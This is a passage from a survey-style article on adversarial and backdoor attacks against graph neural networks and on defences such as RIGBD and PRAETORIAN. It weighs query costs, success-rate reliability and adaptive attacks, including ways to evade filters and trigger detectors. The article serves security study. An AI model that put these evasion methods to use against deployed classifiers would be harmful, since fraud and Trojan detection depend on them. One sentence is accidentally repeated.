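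The estimate covers only the queries made until G²-SNIA overtook its rivals. Training was set to stop after 20 evaluations without improvement, so a full run would take at least 39 million queries unless it reached a preset limit first. However, the agent needed more training to overtake the surrogate attacks on the GCN than on the other three architectures.

How much an attacker gains from querying also depends on the victim model. Averaged over the six labels, the fully trained agent succeeded 81.5% of the time against the GCN, compared with 78.3% for the best surrogate attack, which never queried the victim. An attacker with the training labels would therefore gain about three percentage points from millions of queries. Against GCNII, a deeper relative of the GCN, the gap was 15 points. The surrogate had the same training data as the victim, and an attacker with fewer labels would presumably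 have more reason to query.

#### Rewards that need fewer queries

The number of queries per episode depends on how often the agent gets a reward. In its label-only form, RL-S2V gets a reward only for the finished graph, so each episode needs one query however many edges the agent changes. A hundred thousand episodes would take 100,000 queries, compared with 5.4 million for an agent that checks the scores after each of 54 words over the same number of episodes. But RL-S2V learns less from each episode, so it may need more of them. Dai and colleagues don't say how many episodes it used.

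Training G2A2C takes at least about 4,000 queries, if each epoch covers 1,000 targets with one edge each. This minimum is based on the experimental settings Ju and colleagues give, in which training stops after three epochs without improvement. The estimate of more than 100,000 queries assumed 100 epochs without improvement. The true number could be far above either minimum.

Query counts also depend on what counts as one query. In G²-SNIA's training, a query returns the scores of a single node, while in EvA it returns the predicted labels of all 281 attacked nodes on an altered copy of the graph. EvA's 512,000 queries therefore yield about 144 million labels, so the price of the attack would differ greatly depending on whether a service charged per prediction or per graph.

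### The cost of the next target

Once trained, G²-SNIA needs no feedback during an attack. It chooses words using the target's neighbourhood and the average features of papers that the victim gives the desired label. The attacker has to collect the victim's labels for the whole network once, and might make one more query per target to check the result.

Training takes 6.55 million queries, so it saves queries over a search at 1,000 per target only after about 6,550 targets. This version of Citeseer has 2,110 papers. An agent trained for a single label might need less training, but it would still have to be reused well beyond its original targets to be worthwhile. The paper doesn't test such reuse, because the training targets come from the same set of nodes used to measure success.

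There is better evidence that RL-S2V can be reused on new targets. On the Finance network, Dai and colleagues trained the agent on 812 nodes and then had it attack 800 others without queries. They also give the computing time for a single attack, which grows with the number of nodes and edges for both RL-S2V and the genetic algorithm. These times exclude RL-S2V's training, so they apply only to attacks made once the agent has been trained.

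#### Practice also uses up edits

An edit budget normally covers only the finished attack. G²-SNIA's budget is one fake node and one edge, but each of its 121,000 training episodes starts with a new, empty fake node. An attacker who practised on a live platform would have to create 121,000 accounts, or repeatedly clear and reuse a smaller number. Practice on this scale would involve adding or deleting many friends in a short time, which Dai and colleagues give as an example of suspicious behaviour on a social network.

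Long training is therefore plausible only if the attacker can query the model on hypothetical graphs. A private copy of the model allows this, as does a service that accepts whole graphs from its users, but a platform that classifies its own members normally doesn't.

### Fraud, recommendations and rumours

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) study a group of fraudsters that adds nodes to a graph so that a detector classifies the group's existing fraud nodes as benign. The attack, MonTi, generates all the new nodes and edges at once with a transformer, a network that weighs every input against every other. It can give some fake nodes more edges than others, whereas earlier attacks set the same edge limit for each. Choi and colleagues report that MonTi outperformed earlier injection attacks on five real-world graphs.

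MonTi makes no queries during the attack, which suits fraud detection, where a platform has little reason to publish its scores. Instead, the attacker needs the original graph, some of the labels and a surrogate model. How realistic this is varies among the study's three cases. Anyone can read a review site and post under several names, and much the same is true of fake news on social media. Medical insurance records are private, and the study's example of insurance fraud involves doctors or insurance agents who help obtain fake diagnoses. Working with them lets an attacker create links that an ordinary customer can't, but it also means the attack relies on insiders.

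Choi and colleagues also simplify the detector's task by using graphs with one type of link. They point out that specialised fraud detectors are harder to attack than ordinary GNNs, because their designers expect fraudsters to connect to honest users. Results against a plain GCN may therefore overstate what a fraudster could do to a real detector.

Links are easiest to create in recommender systems and rumour detection. Rating a product links a user to it without anyone's consent, and replying to a public post links the reply to it. But an attacker who tests the replies in *SINCon* on the live site posts every failed attempt publicly.

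### Circuits

Hardware security comes closest to the conditions that query-based attacks assume. GNN tools examine a circuit as a graph of gates and wires, for example to find malicious additions (hardware Trojans) or recognise stolen designs. The attacker supplies the circuit and so controls the whole graph. In *AttackGNN*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2024) trained a reinforcement-learning agent that needs only the tool's scores or labels. They report success against five tools on every circuit tested.

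The circuit attacker has less freedom to edit than the table's edge attackers. Adding a single wire to an adder can change what it computes, or break the design rules by connecting two outputs to the same input. The agent therefore chooses only among changes that preserve the circuit's function. It also can't set node features directly.

Each trial is also slow. Gohil and colleagues note that rebuilding a large circuit after a change can take several minutes, and that the tools take longer to analyse large circuits. At three minutes per trial, G²-SNIA's 6.55 million queries would take 37 years on one machine. Gohil and colleagues gave rewards less often to speed up training, and trained one agent for all the tools instead of a separate agent for each.

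Planting a backdoor in these tools also requires access to the training circuits. *GRAFT* (2026), a study of such backdoors, warns that an attacker could use one to hide a Trojan or pass off a pirated design as legitimate. But some GNN tools break the obfuscation that protects a design from copying, and *PoisonedGNN* (2023) points out that a backdoor in such a tool would protect the design's owner.

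### When the owner retrains

The experiments with MonTi, AttackGNN and G²-SNIA all keep the victim model fixed after training, and none of the three studies measures how often real owners retrain. Frequent retraining would give NIPA and the random-graph backdoor more opportunities if the altered data stay in the training set, because both attacks can take effect only when the owner trains on those data. It would hinder an agent that learns by querying, which needs the victim to stay much the same until the agent has finished learning. If the owner retrained every week, 76 days of practice would span about eleven versions of the model.

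## How far do the reported success rates show real vulnerability?

An attack exposes a mistake only if the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. Dai and colleagues could verify this on their artificial graphs but not on real networks. For the real networks, they thought the correct answer had very probably stayed the same, because each attack deleted only a single nearby edge and left the features unchanged.

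Dai and colleagues inspected individual attacks by their gradient method and judged two of them differently. In one, the GCN changed its prediction after the target lost a single neighbour of its own class, although others remained, and they call the model over-sensitive in that case. In the other, the attacked edge led to a neighbour of a different class, but that neighbour connected the target to a large group of papers from the target's own class. They consider the GCN's new prediction reasonable in this second case, although a success rate counts both as errors.

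### How few edges can change the right answer?

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) built a test where they could compute the right answer after any change. They generated graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, which assigns each node to one of two classes by a coin flip and draws its features from a bell curve around the centre of its class. The model then links each pair of nodes with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. With 1,000 nodes, $p = 0.63\%$ and $q = 0.15\%$, a node has about as many same-class and different-class links as a paper in Cora. The setting $K$ is the distance between the class centres in standard deviations, so a larger $K$ means more informative features.

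Anyone who knows how the graph was generated can calculate how probable each class is for a node, given the node's features, its links and the other nodes' labels. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no other classifier is more accurate on average. Gosch and colleagues treat the class it picks as the true class.

An example with one node shows how fragile that answer can be. Take a node with three neighbours in its own class, one in the other class, and features that are exactly average for its class. Each link multiplies the odds of the neighbour's class by $p/q = 4.2$, so the four links together favour the true class by $4.2^2$, or 17.6 to 1. The features multiply this by $e^{K^2/2}$, which for $K = 1$ is 1.65 and brings the odds to 29 to 1. Each added link to the other class divides the odds by 4.2. They fall to 6.9, 1.65 and then 0.39, so the third added link changes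 the most probable class. With $K = 5$, the features alone favour the true class by about 270,000 to 1, and the attacker needs to add eleven links.

The table gives the share of nodes whose most probable class changed when Gosch and colleagues linked them to nodes of the other class.

| Edges added | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
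| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Node's own number of links, plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At $K = 1$, an attacker with three edges per node would therefore change the Bayes classifier's answer on 46.8% of nodes. If every changed prediction counts as a success, all of these count as successful attacks, even though the classifier is already optimal.

This problem affects single-edge attacks much less. Even with almost useless features ($K = 0.1$), one edge changed the most probable class of only 14.3% of nodes. Changed classes are therefore unlikely to explain the rises of more than 40 percentage points that TEANI and TIRBA achieved against a GCN on Cora. ATAG-LLM's results on Fitness-small are more doubtful, because the attacker could add more fake nodes than an average product has neighbours. The comparison is loose, because a fake node has no true class and a product description may be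 more informative than the features at $K = 1$.

The comparison is loose because a fake node has no true class and a product description may be more informative than the features at $K = 1$.

A node's most probable class given the graph isn't always its actual class. The block model assigns classes first and then generates links based on them, so rewiring a node doesn't change its class. A fraudster who befriends honest customers is still a fraudster, and a bank that approves the loan loses money even if the best possible classifier would have approved it too. A better model can fix errors caused by over-sensitivity to changes in the graph, but if the altered graph makes the wrong class most probable, the bank needs other data.

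### Models that are too stable

Gosch and colleagues also looked for the opposite failure, where the true class changes and the model keeps its old answer. They call this over-robustness and measure it as

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

Here $R(f)$ is the number of edge changes that model $f$ withstands, divided by the node's number of links and averaged over nodes. $R(f,g)$ counts only the changes that $f$ withstands before the Bayes classifier $g$ gives a different answer. If a model withstands four changes on a node and the true class flips at the fourth, only three count as useful robustness, and the over-robust share is a quarter.

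With a budget equal to each node's number of links and $K = 0.5$, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness to a deliberately weak attack was over-robustness. This attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. Under Nettack, a much stronger attack, the share was 11.4%. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, reduced the share under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

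Real networks have no Bayes classifier to compare with, so the evidence from them is indirect. On Cora-ML, the median paper with a single link kept its predicted label until the attacker added more than ten links to papers in one other class. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most stable cases. But the words in a paper may identify its subject so well that ten misleading links shouldn't matter, as with $K = 5$.

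### Looking normal on average

A change can preserve the true label and still be easy to spot. To check for this, Sun and colleagues compared statistics of the whole graph before and after NIPA added its fake nodes, including the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally links are spread over the nodes, and the path length, which is the average number of steps between two nodes.

| Network | Fake nodes | Gini coefficient | Path length | Triangles |
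|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | None | 0.397 | 6.31 | 1,558 |
| Cora-ML | 1% | 0.404 | 6.06 | 1,566 |
| Cora-ML | 10% | 0.463 | 6.14 | 1,612 |
| Citeseer | None | 0.427 | 9.31 | 1,083 |
| Citeseer | 1% | 0.427 | 8.38 | 1,091 |
| Citeseer | 10% | 0.487 | 7.37 | 1,214 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the poisoned graphs are very similar to the clean ones, but that more fake nodes make the attack more noticeable. This is a problem for NIPA, which did most of its damage with 10% fake nodes. The PubMed figures also probably contain a mistake. With 5% fake nodes, which add about 4,400 edges, four of the five statistics match the clean graph almost to the fourth decimal place, even though 2% fake nodes changed all four.

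Even accurate figures of this kind are weak evidence that an attack would go unnoticed. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of random pairs of edges can rewire an entire graph without changing any node's number of links. The statistics also ignore features, and a defender would probably notice NIPA's noisy features first.

### Do fake nodes resemble their neighbours?

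Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, looked at individual nodes instead. Their measure is based on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. For a node $u$ it is

$$h_u = \cos(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u}} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{X_v}{\sqrt{d_v}},$$

where $X_u$ holds the node's features, $\mathcal{N}(u)$ its neighbours and $d_u$ its number of links. Suppose a node with features (1, 0) has two neighbours with the same features and four links each. Its homophily is 1. A fake neighbour with features (0, 1) and no other links lowers it to 0.71. A fake neighbour with features (0.6, 0.8) lowers it only to 0.89, but probably does less damage to the prediction.

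Chen and colleagues first argue that node injection is more powerful than editing edges. For any edge that an editing attack adds between two nodes, an injecting attacker can add a fake node linked to both, give it features with the same effect, and then optimise those features further. They prove, for a simplified GNN without nonlinear functions, that the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best editing attack with the same budget, although the budgets aren't quite equal because a fake node with two edges counts the same as one edited edge.

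The extra optimisation also makes the attack easier to defend against, because under this construction each step makes the fake node less similar to its target. A defender who deletes edges between dissimilar nodes can then remove the fake edges and keep most of the real ones. Chen and colleagues prove that injection loses its advantage against such a defender, again for the simplified GNN and with idealised features that follow directly from the labels.

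Their remedy for the attacker is an extra term in the loss, which they call the harmonious adversarial objective:

$$\mathcal{L}^{h} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} - \frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{fake}}|}\sum_{u \in V_{\text{fake}}} h_u.$$

The attacker minimises the total, so a larger $\lambda$ favours fake nodes that resemble their neighbours. On Cora, the best defence based on homophily was 85.7% accurate without an attack. TDGIA, which designs features with a surrogate's gradients, reduced accuracy only slightly without the extra term, to 83.4%, but to 57.0% with it. AGIA, which also uses gradients to choose the edges, reduced it to 83.4% and 47.2% respectively. A network that ignored all links was 61.8% accurate, so under either attack with the extra term, the owner would have done better without the graph. Stronger combinations of defences still kept at least 75% accuracy.

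The extra term makes the attack somewhat less damaging when there is no defence. Liu and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in their QUGIA experiments, which also included the reinforcement-learning attack G2A2C. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that remained after each attack on the same version of Cora, averaged over three models, with fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph. ATDGIA is a variant of TDGIA.

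| Attack | Undefended | Undefended, extra term | Defended | Defended, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 87.4% | 92.9% | 98.9% | 90.2% |
| ATDGIA | 84.9% | 87.5% | 98.5% | 81.9% |
| AGIA | 86.0% | 87.7% | 98.7% | 82.8% |
| G2A2C | 89.7% | – | 90.4% | – |

Without the extra term, the gradient attacks did almost nothing to defended models, which fits Chen and colleagues' argument well. G2A2C doesn't fit it here, because it did nearly as much damage to defended models as to undefended ones, and more on PubMed. One possible reason is that G2A2C penalises continuous features that stray from the real distribution. On the two networks where features record words, the defended models kept more than 98% of their accuracy against G2A2C. Chen and colleagues left tests of RL-S2V and NIPA against these defences for future work.

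### What happens when other researchers repeat the tests?

Most success rates for non-gradient attacks come from the attack's inventors, who also choose the networks, the target model and the competing attacks. In a typical case, Sun and colleagues tested NIPA against an undefended GCN on three citation networks. They compared it with two attacks that place edges by simple random rules and with a gradient attack for existing edges that they adapted themselves.

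Simple attacks can have much of the effect of learned ones. On Citeseer nodes that RL-S2V had never queried, its edge deletions lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while random deletions lowered it by 4.6.

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent re-evaluation, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, with 453,461 training runs. They tested six published attacks that edit edges, mostly using gradients, and a naive attack of their own that picks edges by the nodes' features and number of links. They tuned every victim model on clean data, as a real owner would, and used several random splits of the data. The study includes no reinforcement-learning, injection or backdoor attacks, so it is relevant to those only through shared test conditions.

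The table shows how often three of the attacks caused a misclassification by changing one edge of a trained model's input. GNNGuard is a GNN that reduces or removes the influence of dissimilar neighbours. Squirrel is a network of Wikipedia pages in which links often join pages of different classes.

| Network | Victim | Naive attack | Nettack | PRBCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 13.2% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
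| Cora | GNNGuard | 6.3% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| PubMed | GCN | 10.9% | 33.7% | 29.6% |
| PubMed | GNNGuard | 6.5% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Squirrel | GCN | 24.9% | 1.9% | 69.9% |

On the undefended citation networks, the sophisticated attacks had a clear enough advantage over the naive one to justify their complexity. With defences in place, most of that advantage disappeared, and the naive attack had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings. The type of network mattered just as much. Nettack's average rank among the seven attacks worsened from 1.64 on citation networks to 5.48 on the two Wikipedia networks, while that of FGA, a simpler gradient attack, improved from 3.10 to 1.92. An attack tested only on Cora and similar citation networks may therefore do much worse elsewhere.

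The choice of targets also has a large effect on success rates. Many papers follow Nettack's procedure, which takes ten nodes that the model classifies with high confidence, ten with low confidence and twenty at random. This selects few nodes with many links. When Ngo and colleagues included such nodes, the attacks caused the model to misclassify only 5% to 28% of them, even with no defence. Tuning the victim model changed the success rate of one attack, SGA, against a GIN by an average of 15.27 points. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes less vulnerable on PubMed.

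#### One attack, two results

Injection attacks show similar reversals. Chen et al. and Liu et al. both tested three attacks with the homophily term on the same version of Citeseer, against defences that use homophily. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that remained, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Attack with extra term | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
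| TDGIA | 81% | 92% |
| ATDGIA | 82% | 88% |
| AGIA | 94% | 86% |

The strongest attack in one paper is the weakest in the other. Chen and colleagues report results for the most accurate defence, while Liu and colleagues report an average over three defences, and their attack settings may also differ. Each ranking may be right for its own conditions, but a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

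Backdoor results vary at least as much. In tests with and without defences, Liu and Li recorded success rates of about 48% for GTA, 69% for UGBA and 72% for DPGBA. In tests without defences, Yang and colleagues had reported rates above 90% for all three attacks on every network they tried. Some of the gap may come from the defences. Liu and Li were also promoting a rival attack, which reached 97%.

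### What is a lower bound worth?

Researchers who build attacks can reply that unrealistic experiments can still be useful. If an attack makes a model misclassify 30% of nodes within some budget, the worst possible attack within that budget does at least as much damage, so the success rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. An artificial network or a poor search can only make that bound too low.

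A reported success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability if the true labels survive the attack and the attacker stays within the stated limits. The bound remains valid if the attacker is restricted, for example to seeing labels instead of scores, but not if the attacker has abilities or knowledge that a real one couldn't have. For example, an attack that inserts a fake paper with 0.3 of a word gives no bound for a system that accepts only whole documents. Similarly, a bound for an attacker who knows the entire payment network doesn't hold for a customer who sees only their own payments. The bound also applies only to the model and nodes that were attacked, so a result for an undefended GCN on Cora is not a lower bound for a bank's fraud detector.

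Running several attacks gives a better lower bound on vulnerability than running one, and the extra attacks can take little computation. With Nettack alone, GNNGuard's measured one-edge error rate on PubMed is 2.9%, but the naive attack raises the bound to 6.5%. An exhaustive search, where possible, gives the exact worst case, as in the single-deletion tests of Dai and colleagues.

Lower bounds are much less reliable for comparing models. If an attack succeeds on 10% of nodes in one model and 20% in another, the first model may be more robust, or the attack may be less suited to it. In Gosch and colleagues' block-model experiments, the ranking of models under strong attacks stayed the same whether or not changes to the true class counted as errors, but under weak attacks it could change significantly.

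## Which defences work against these attacks, and where do they fail?

When an attack fails against a defended model, either the defence is good or the attack is poorly suited to defeating it. A certificate removes this ambiguity by ruling out success for every attack up to a stated size, but the certified sizes are small. For most other defences, the only evidence is a test against known attacks, and an attacker who knows of the defence may be able to design an attack that gets past it.

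### Voting on random parts of a graph

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the random-graph trigger, also tested a defence called randomized subsampling. The defender picks a random sample of the graph's node pairs, deletes every link outside it and runs the model on what remains. The defender repeats this 100 times and uses the most common label. If the trigger is small, most samples contain none of its node pairs, so it can't affect the labels they produce.

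The certificate follows from counting those samples. A graph with $n$ nodes has $s = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each sample keeps $z$ of them. A trigger with $T$ nodes changes at most $R = T(T-1)/2$ pairs. The probability that a sample avoids all of these is

$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}.$$

A sample that avoids them is the same with and without the trigger. This includes the node features, because the defender recounts each node's links in the sample. Let $p$ be a lower bound on the probability that a sample of the clean graph gives the winning label. The trigger can change at most a share $1-q$ of the votes, so the label keeps at least $p - (1-q)$. It still wins if that is more than one half, which gives the paper's inequality:

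$$\binom{s-R}{z} > (1.5 - p)\binom{s}{z}.$$

The largest $T$ that satisfies it is the certified trigger size.

A graph with 63 nodes, the average on Twitter, has 1,953 node pairs, and a 10% sample keeps 196 of them. If $p$ is 0.95, $q$ must exceed 0.55.

| Trigger nodes | Pairs changed, at most | $q$ | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.728 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.530 | No |
| 13 | 78 | 0.0002 | No |

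The certificate covers three nodes, while the attack uses 13. Even unanimous votes ($p = 1$) would certify only four. Smaller samples would help, but to certify 13 nodes at $p = 0.95$, the defender could keep only 14 node pairs in each sample. In an average Twitter graph, about seven of those pairs would be linked, which is very little information for judging a user.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows of the defence and the model already contains a backdoor. It ensures only that the trigger won't change the predicted label, which may already have been wrong. The guarantee is also defined by the number of changes among existing nodes, so as written it doesn't cover triggers that attach new ones.

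#### Results beyond the certificate

Subsampling can weaken triggers that are too large to certify. On Twitter, it cut the success rate of a 13-node trigger from 82% to about 43% and lowered clean accuracy by only two percentage points. The undefended backdoored model gave the target label to 28% of fake users' graphs even without a trigger, so the trigger added 54 percentage points, and subsampling removed roughly 70% of that increase. A sample keeps about eight of the trigger's 78 node pairs, which is probably too few for the model to recognise.

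When the trigger had 19 nodes, or 30% of the average graph size, the defence reduced attack success by less than 0.01. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore defeat it by using a larger trigger, although this also changes more of the graph.

The owner has to train the model on subsampled graphs as well. When Zhang and colleagues skipped this step, accuracy on clean Twitter graphs was 43% and the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

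Smoothing has also had mixed results in node classification, where the votes come from copies of the graph with randomly dropped edges. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that smoothing roughly halved the success rate of three learned triggers on Cora, to between 51% and 54%, but lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points.

### Why searching for dense subgraphs fails

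Zhang and colleagues tried searching for dense subgraphs, but this missed most of the random triggers, even though a trigger with a density of 0.8 seems like something such a search should find. It found 13% of the triggers in the Bitcoin graphs, 2% of those in the COLLAB graphs and almost none of those in the Twitter graphs.

The search usually missed the trigger, probably because real networks also contain dense groups, such as people who wrote a paper together. Deleting the links in whatever the search found removed useful information and usually left the trigger in place. Accuracy on clean Twitter graphs fell from 69% to 58%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 82% to 77%. An attacker who expects such a search can also use a sparser trigger.

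### RIGBD: predictions that depend on one edge

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* introduces RIGBD, a defence for node classification from the group behind the learned triggers UGBA and DPGBA. RIGBD relies on the fact that a poisoned node gets the target label because of its trigger, so its prediction should change sharply when the edge to the trigger is removed. A normal node's prediction should change less when it loses an edge, because it usually depends on several neighbours that support the same label.

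1. The owner trains a GNN on the poisoned graph as usual.
2. The owner deletes each edge with a probability of 0.5, records how far every node's prediction moves, and repeats this 20 times on fresh copies of the graph. For this test, the network ignores each node's own features, which would otherwise gain weight as neighbours disappear.
3. The owner ranks the labelled nodes by their total change. The label of the top node is taken as the attacker's target. All nodes above the first two consecutive nodes with other labels become suspects.
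4. The owner trains a new model with the loss

$$\min_f \sum_{i \in V_s} \log f(v_i)_{y_t} + \sum_{j \in V_L \setminus V_s} \ell\big(f(v_j), y_j\big).$$

Here $V_s$ is the set of suspects, $V_L$ is the set of all labelled nodes, and $y_t$ is the suspected target label. The first sum falls as the model becomes less confident in the target label for suspects, so minimising it teaches the model not to rely on the trigger. The second sum is the ordinary training loss.

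Deleting many edges at once also catches triggers with two links to their host. Testing edges one at a time would miss these triggers, because the remaining link keeps them connected. Random deletion removes both links in a quarter of the runs, or about five in 20.

The last step matters because some triggers work even on a model that has never seen them. On Cora, DPGBA's triggers made a cleanly trained GCN choose the target label 35% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. In another test, on the OGB-arxiv citation network, Zhang and colleagues weakened the search until it found only 17% of the poisoned nodes. Deleting the triggers it found left the attack succeeding about 80% of the time, while the special loss reduced this to 1.9%. The triggers resemble each other, so unlearning some weakens the rest.

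In the main tests, RIGBD held GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to success rates below 0.4% on six networks. Clean accuracy was often higher than the undefended GCN's and never more than 1.1 points lower. The tests don't include random triggers or an attacker who designs triggers to survive edge dropping. Such an attacker could add more links between trigger and host. With five links, only one run in 32 would delete them all on average, so about half of the triggers would keep at least one link in every one of 20 runs.

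### PRAETORIAN: correlation and influence

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang and colleagues, May 2026) presents PRAETORIAN, a defence built on the premise that any trigger must outweigh the host's real neighbours. A trigger can do this with many nodes that work together or with a few very influential ones, and PRAETORIAN has a score for each case.

The internal-correlation score measures how well a network can reconstruct a node's hidden features from the nodes around it. Trigger nodes follow a repeated pattern, so they should be easy to reconstruct. The score is $1/(1-c)^3$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the real and reconstructed features. A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8 and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1,000, so the most predictable nodes score far higher than the rest.

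The external-influence score measures how much the predictions for a node's neighbours change when the owner hides that node's features. PRAETORIAN combines the two scores and passes them along the edges, so that poisoned nodes receive high scores from their triggers. It then ranks the nodes, treats those above the largest gap in scores as suspicious, and finds the triggers near them. Finally, it trains a new model without either group, using an extra loss term that penalises predicting the target label for the removed nodes.

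PRAETORIAN's internal correlation and external influence scores are both necessary. On OGB-arxiv, GTA succeeded 96% of the time when PRAETORIAN used only internal correlation. With only external influence, DPGBA succeeded 93% of the time and the random trigger 49%, about the same as without a defence.

The table shows success rates averaged over Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. SBA is the random-trigger attack, and GNNGuard is the GNN that gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours. The last column compares clean accuracy with that of a GCN trained on the clean graph.

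| Defence | SBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 96.5% | 96.2% | 93.4% | 1.6 points |
| GNNGuard | 20.9% | 12.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 3.1 points |
| RIGBD | 26.2% | 68.7% | 47.0% | 79.6% | 3.1 points |
| PRAETORIAN | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6 points |

PRAETORIAN also did little harm on clean graphs, where it flagged about three nodes or fewer on average and lowered accuracy by at most 0.22 points. It is slow, taking 26 minutes to score the nodes of OGB-arxiv, but a faster version cut detection time by 95%.

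#### Why did RIGBD do so much worse?

RIGBD's inventors reported near-zero attack success rates against their defence, but Yang and colleagues measured an average of 55%. Yang and colleagues poisoned fewer nodes on Cora and PubMed, which could make detection harder on those datasets. But on OGB-arxiv, both groups poisoned 565 nodes and attached three-node triggers, and GTA's success rate under RIGBD was still 0.01% in the inventors' tests and 94.6% in Yang and colleagues' tests.

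Part of the explanation may be that RIGBD takes the target label from a single node. If a normal node ranks first, the owner trains the new model against the wrong label and the backdoor survives. Yang and colleagues also tuned the attacks before applying the defences, and they were promoting a rival method.

Another defence tested in both papers removes outlying nodes, and its results depend heavily on the test protocol. On Cora, it reduced GTA's success rate to 0.04% in RIGBD's paper but left it at 98.5% in PRAETORIAN's. Yang and colleagues applied it only during training, although an owner can also use it to remove triggers from new data. PRAETORIAN's own near-zero rates call for some of the same caution until a third group tests it.

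#### Attackers who know of PRAETORIAN

PRAETORIAN's tests, unlike RIGBD's main tests, include several attacks designed to defeat the defence being tested. One attaches single-node triggers, which have no internal pattern, only to training nodes that already have the target label, so that removing the trigger changes little. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, a version based on DPGBA succeeded 54% of the time without the defence and 18% with it. Poisoning more nodes made the attack easier to detect, and with 40 it succeeded 0.4% of the time against the defence.

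Another attack optimises the trigger against PRAETORIAN. It succeeded 3.0% of the time when the attacker had partial knowledge of the defence and 0% when the attacker had full knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge could also use the partial-knowledge attack, so the 0% suggests that the search for a trigger was poor rather than that the defence is perfect.

The most successful adaptive attack is a variant of the random trigger. The attacker adds random noise to the trigger's features, which makes them harder to reconstruct, and uses larger triggers or more poisoned nodes, so that no single node needs much influence. On Cora, this attack succeeded at rates of 80% or more despite the defence. Yang and colleagues note that it adds many noisy nodes and usually lowers clean accuracy, though some versions lowered it very little. An attacker who can add enough nodes unnoticed can therefore beat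 the strongest of these defences without a learned trigger.

PRAETORIAN and RIGBD both look for poisoned nodes within one large graph. Both would need a redesign to protect the Twitter classifier, which labels whole graphs.

### Training on altered graphs

Removing poisoned data doesn't help against evasion and node injection, because these attacks don't change the training data. One defence is to train the model on altered graphs so that it depends less on any particular edge.

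In 2018, Dai and colleagues tried deleting random edges at every training step, a defence that takes little computation. The table gives a GCN's accuracy before and after their reinforcement-learning attack, RL-S2V, deleted one edge near each target.

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, edge dropping | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, edge dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
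| Cora | 81.0% | 81.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| PubMed | 79.9% | 79.5% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| Finance | 88.7% | 88.6% | 85.4% | 85.8% |

Randomly dropping edges during training barely lowered clean accuracy, but it reduced the attack's damage by less than one point on average. Dai and colleagues call this adversarial training, although random deletions are much weaker than the ones an attacker would choose.

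Full adversarial training uses the attacker's best changes at every step:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde{G}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G}), y\big)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximization attacks the current model within a budget, and the outer minimization trains the model to withstand that attack. Dai and colleagues expected that adding attacked graphs to the training set would help but didn't test this. Yang and colleagues note that adversarial training takes much more computation and can lower accuracy on clean data.

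The choice of inner attack is also a problem for adversarial training. The genetic algorithm of 2018 needs about 1,000 predictions per target, so attacking Cora's 140 training papers once would take about 140,000 predictions, and the attacks would have to be repeated as the model changes during training. The model's owner has the gradients and would probably use a faster gradient attack. The model might then learn to withstand the changes that a gradient attack finds but not the combinations of edges that a search like EvA finds.

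### Filtering dissimilar neighbours

Filters take little compute, but how well they work depends heavily on the graph. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* includes a test of Jaccard, a simple filter that deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. The attack, Nettack, added five edges per target before training. On PubMed, the filter raised accuracy on the attacked nodes from 65.8% to 83.5%. On Cora, it raised accuracy only from 57.6% to 63.2%, and it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points when there was no attack.

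In RIGBD's tests on Citeseer, GNNGuard's clean accuracy was about 10 to 13 points below that of an ordinary GCN. An attacker who knows of a filter can also make fake nodes resemble their neighbours to get past it. Some gradient-based injection attacks do this by adding a homophily term to their loss.

A query-based attacker may not need to know that the filter exists. If the attacker queries the defended model, edits that the filter blocks bring no reward, so the search moves towards edits that pass it. This may be another reason why G2A2C, the reinforcement-learning injection attack, did nearly as much damage to defended models as to undefended ones in Liu and colleagues' tests. A fixed set of edits designed on an undefended surrogate is therefore a weak test of a defence.

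### Cleaning a graph with diffusion

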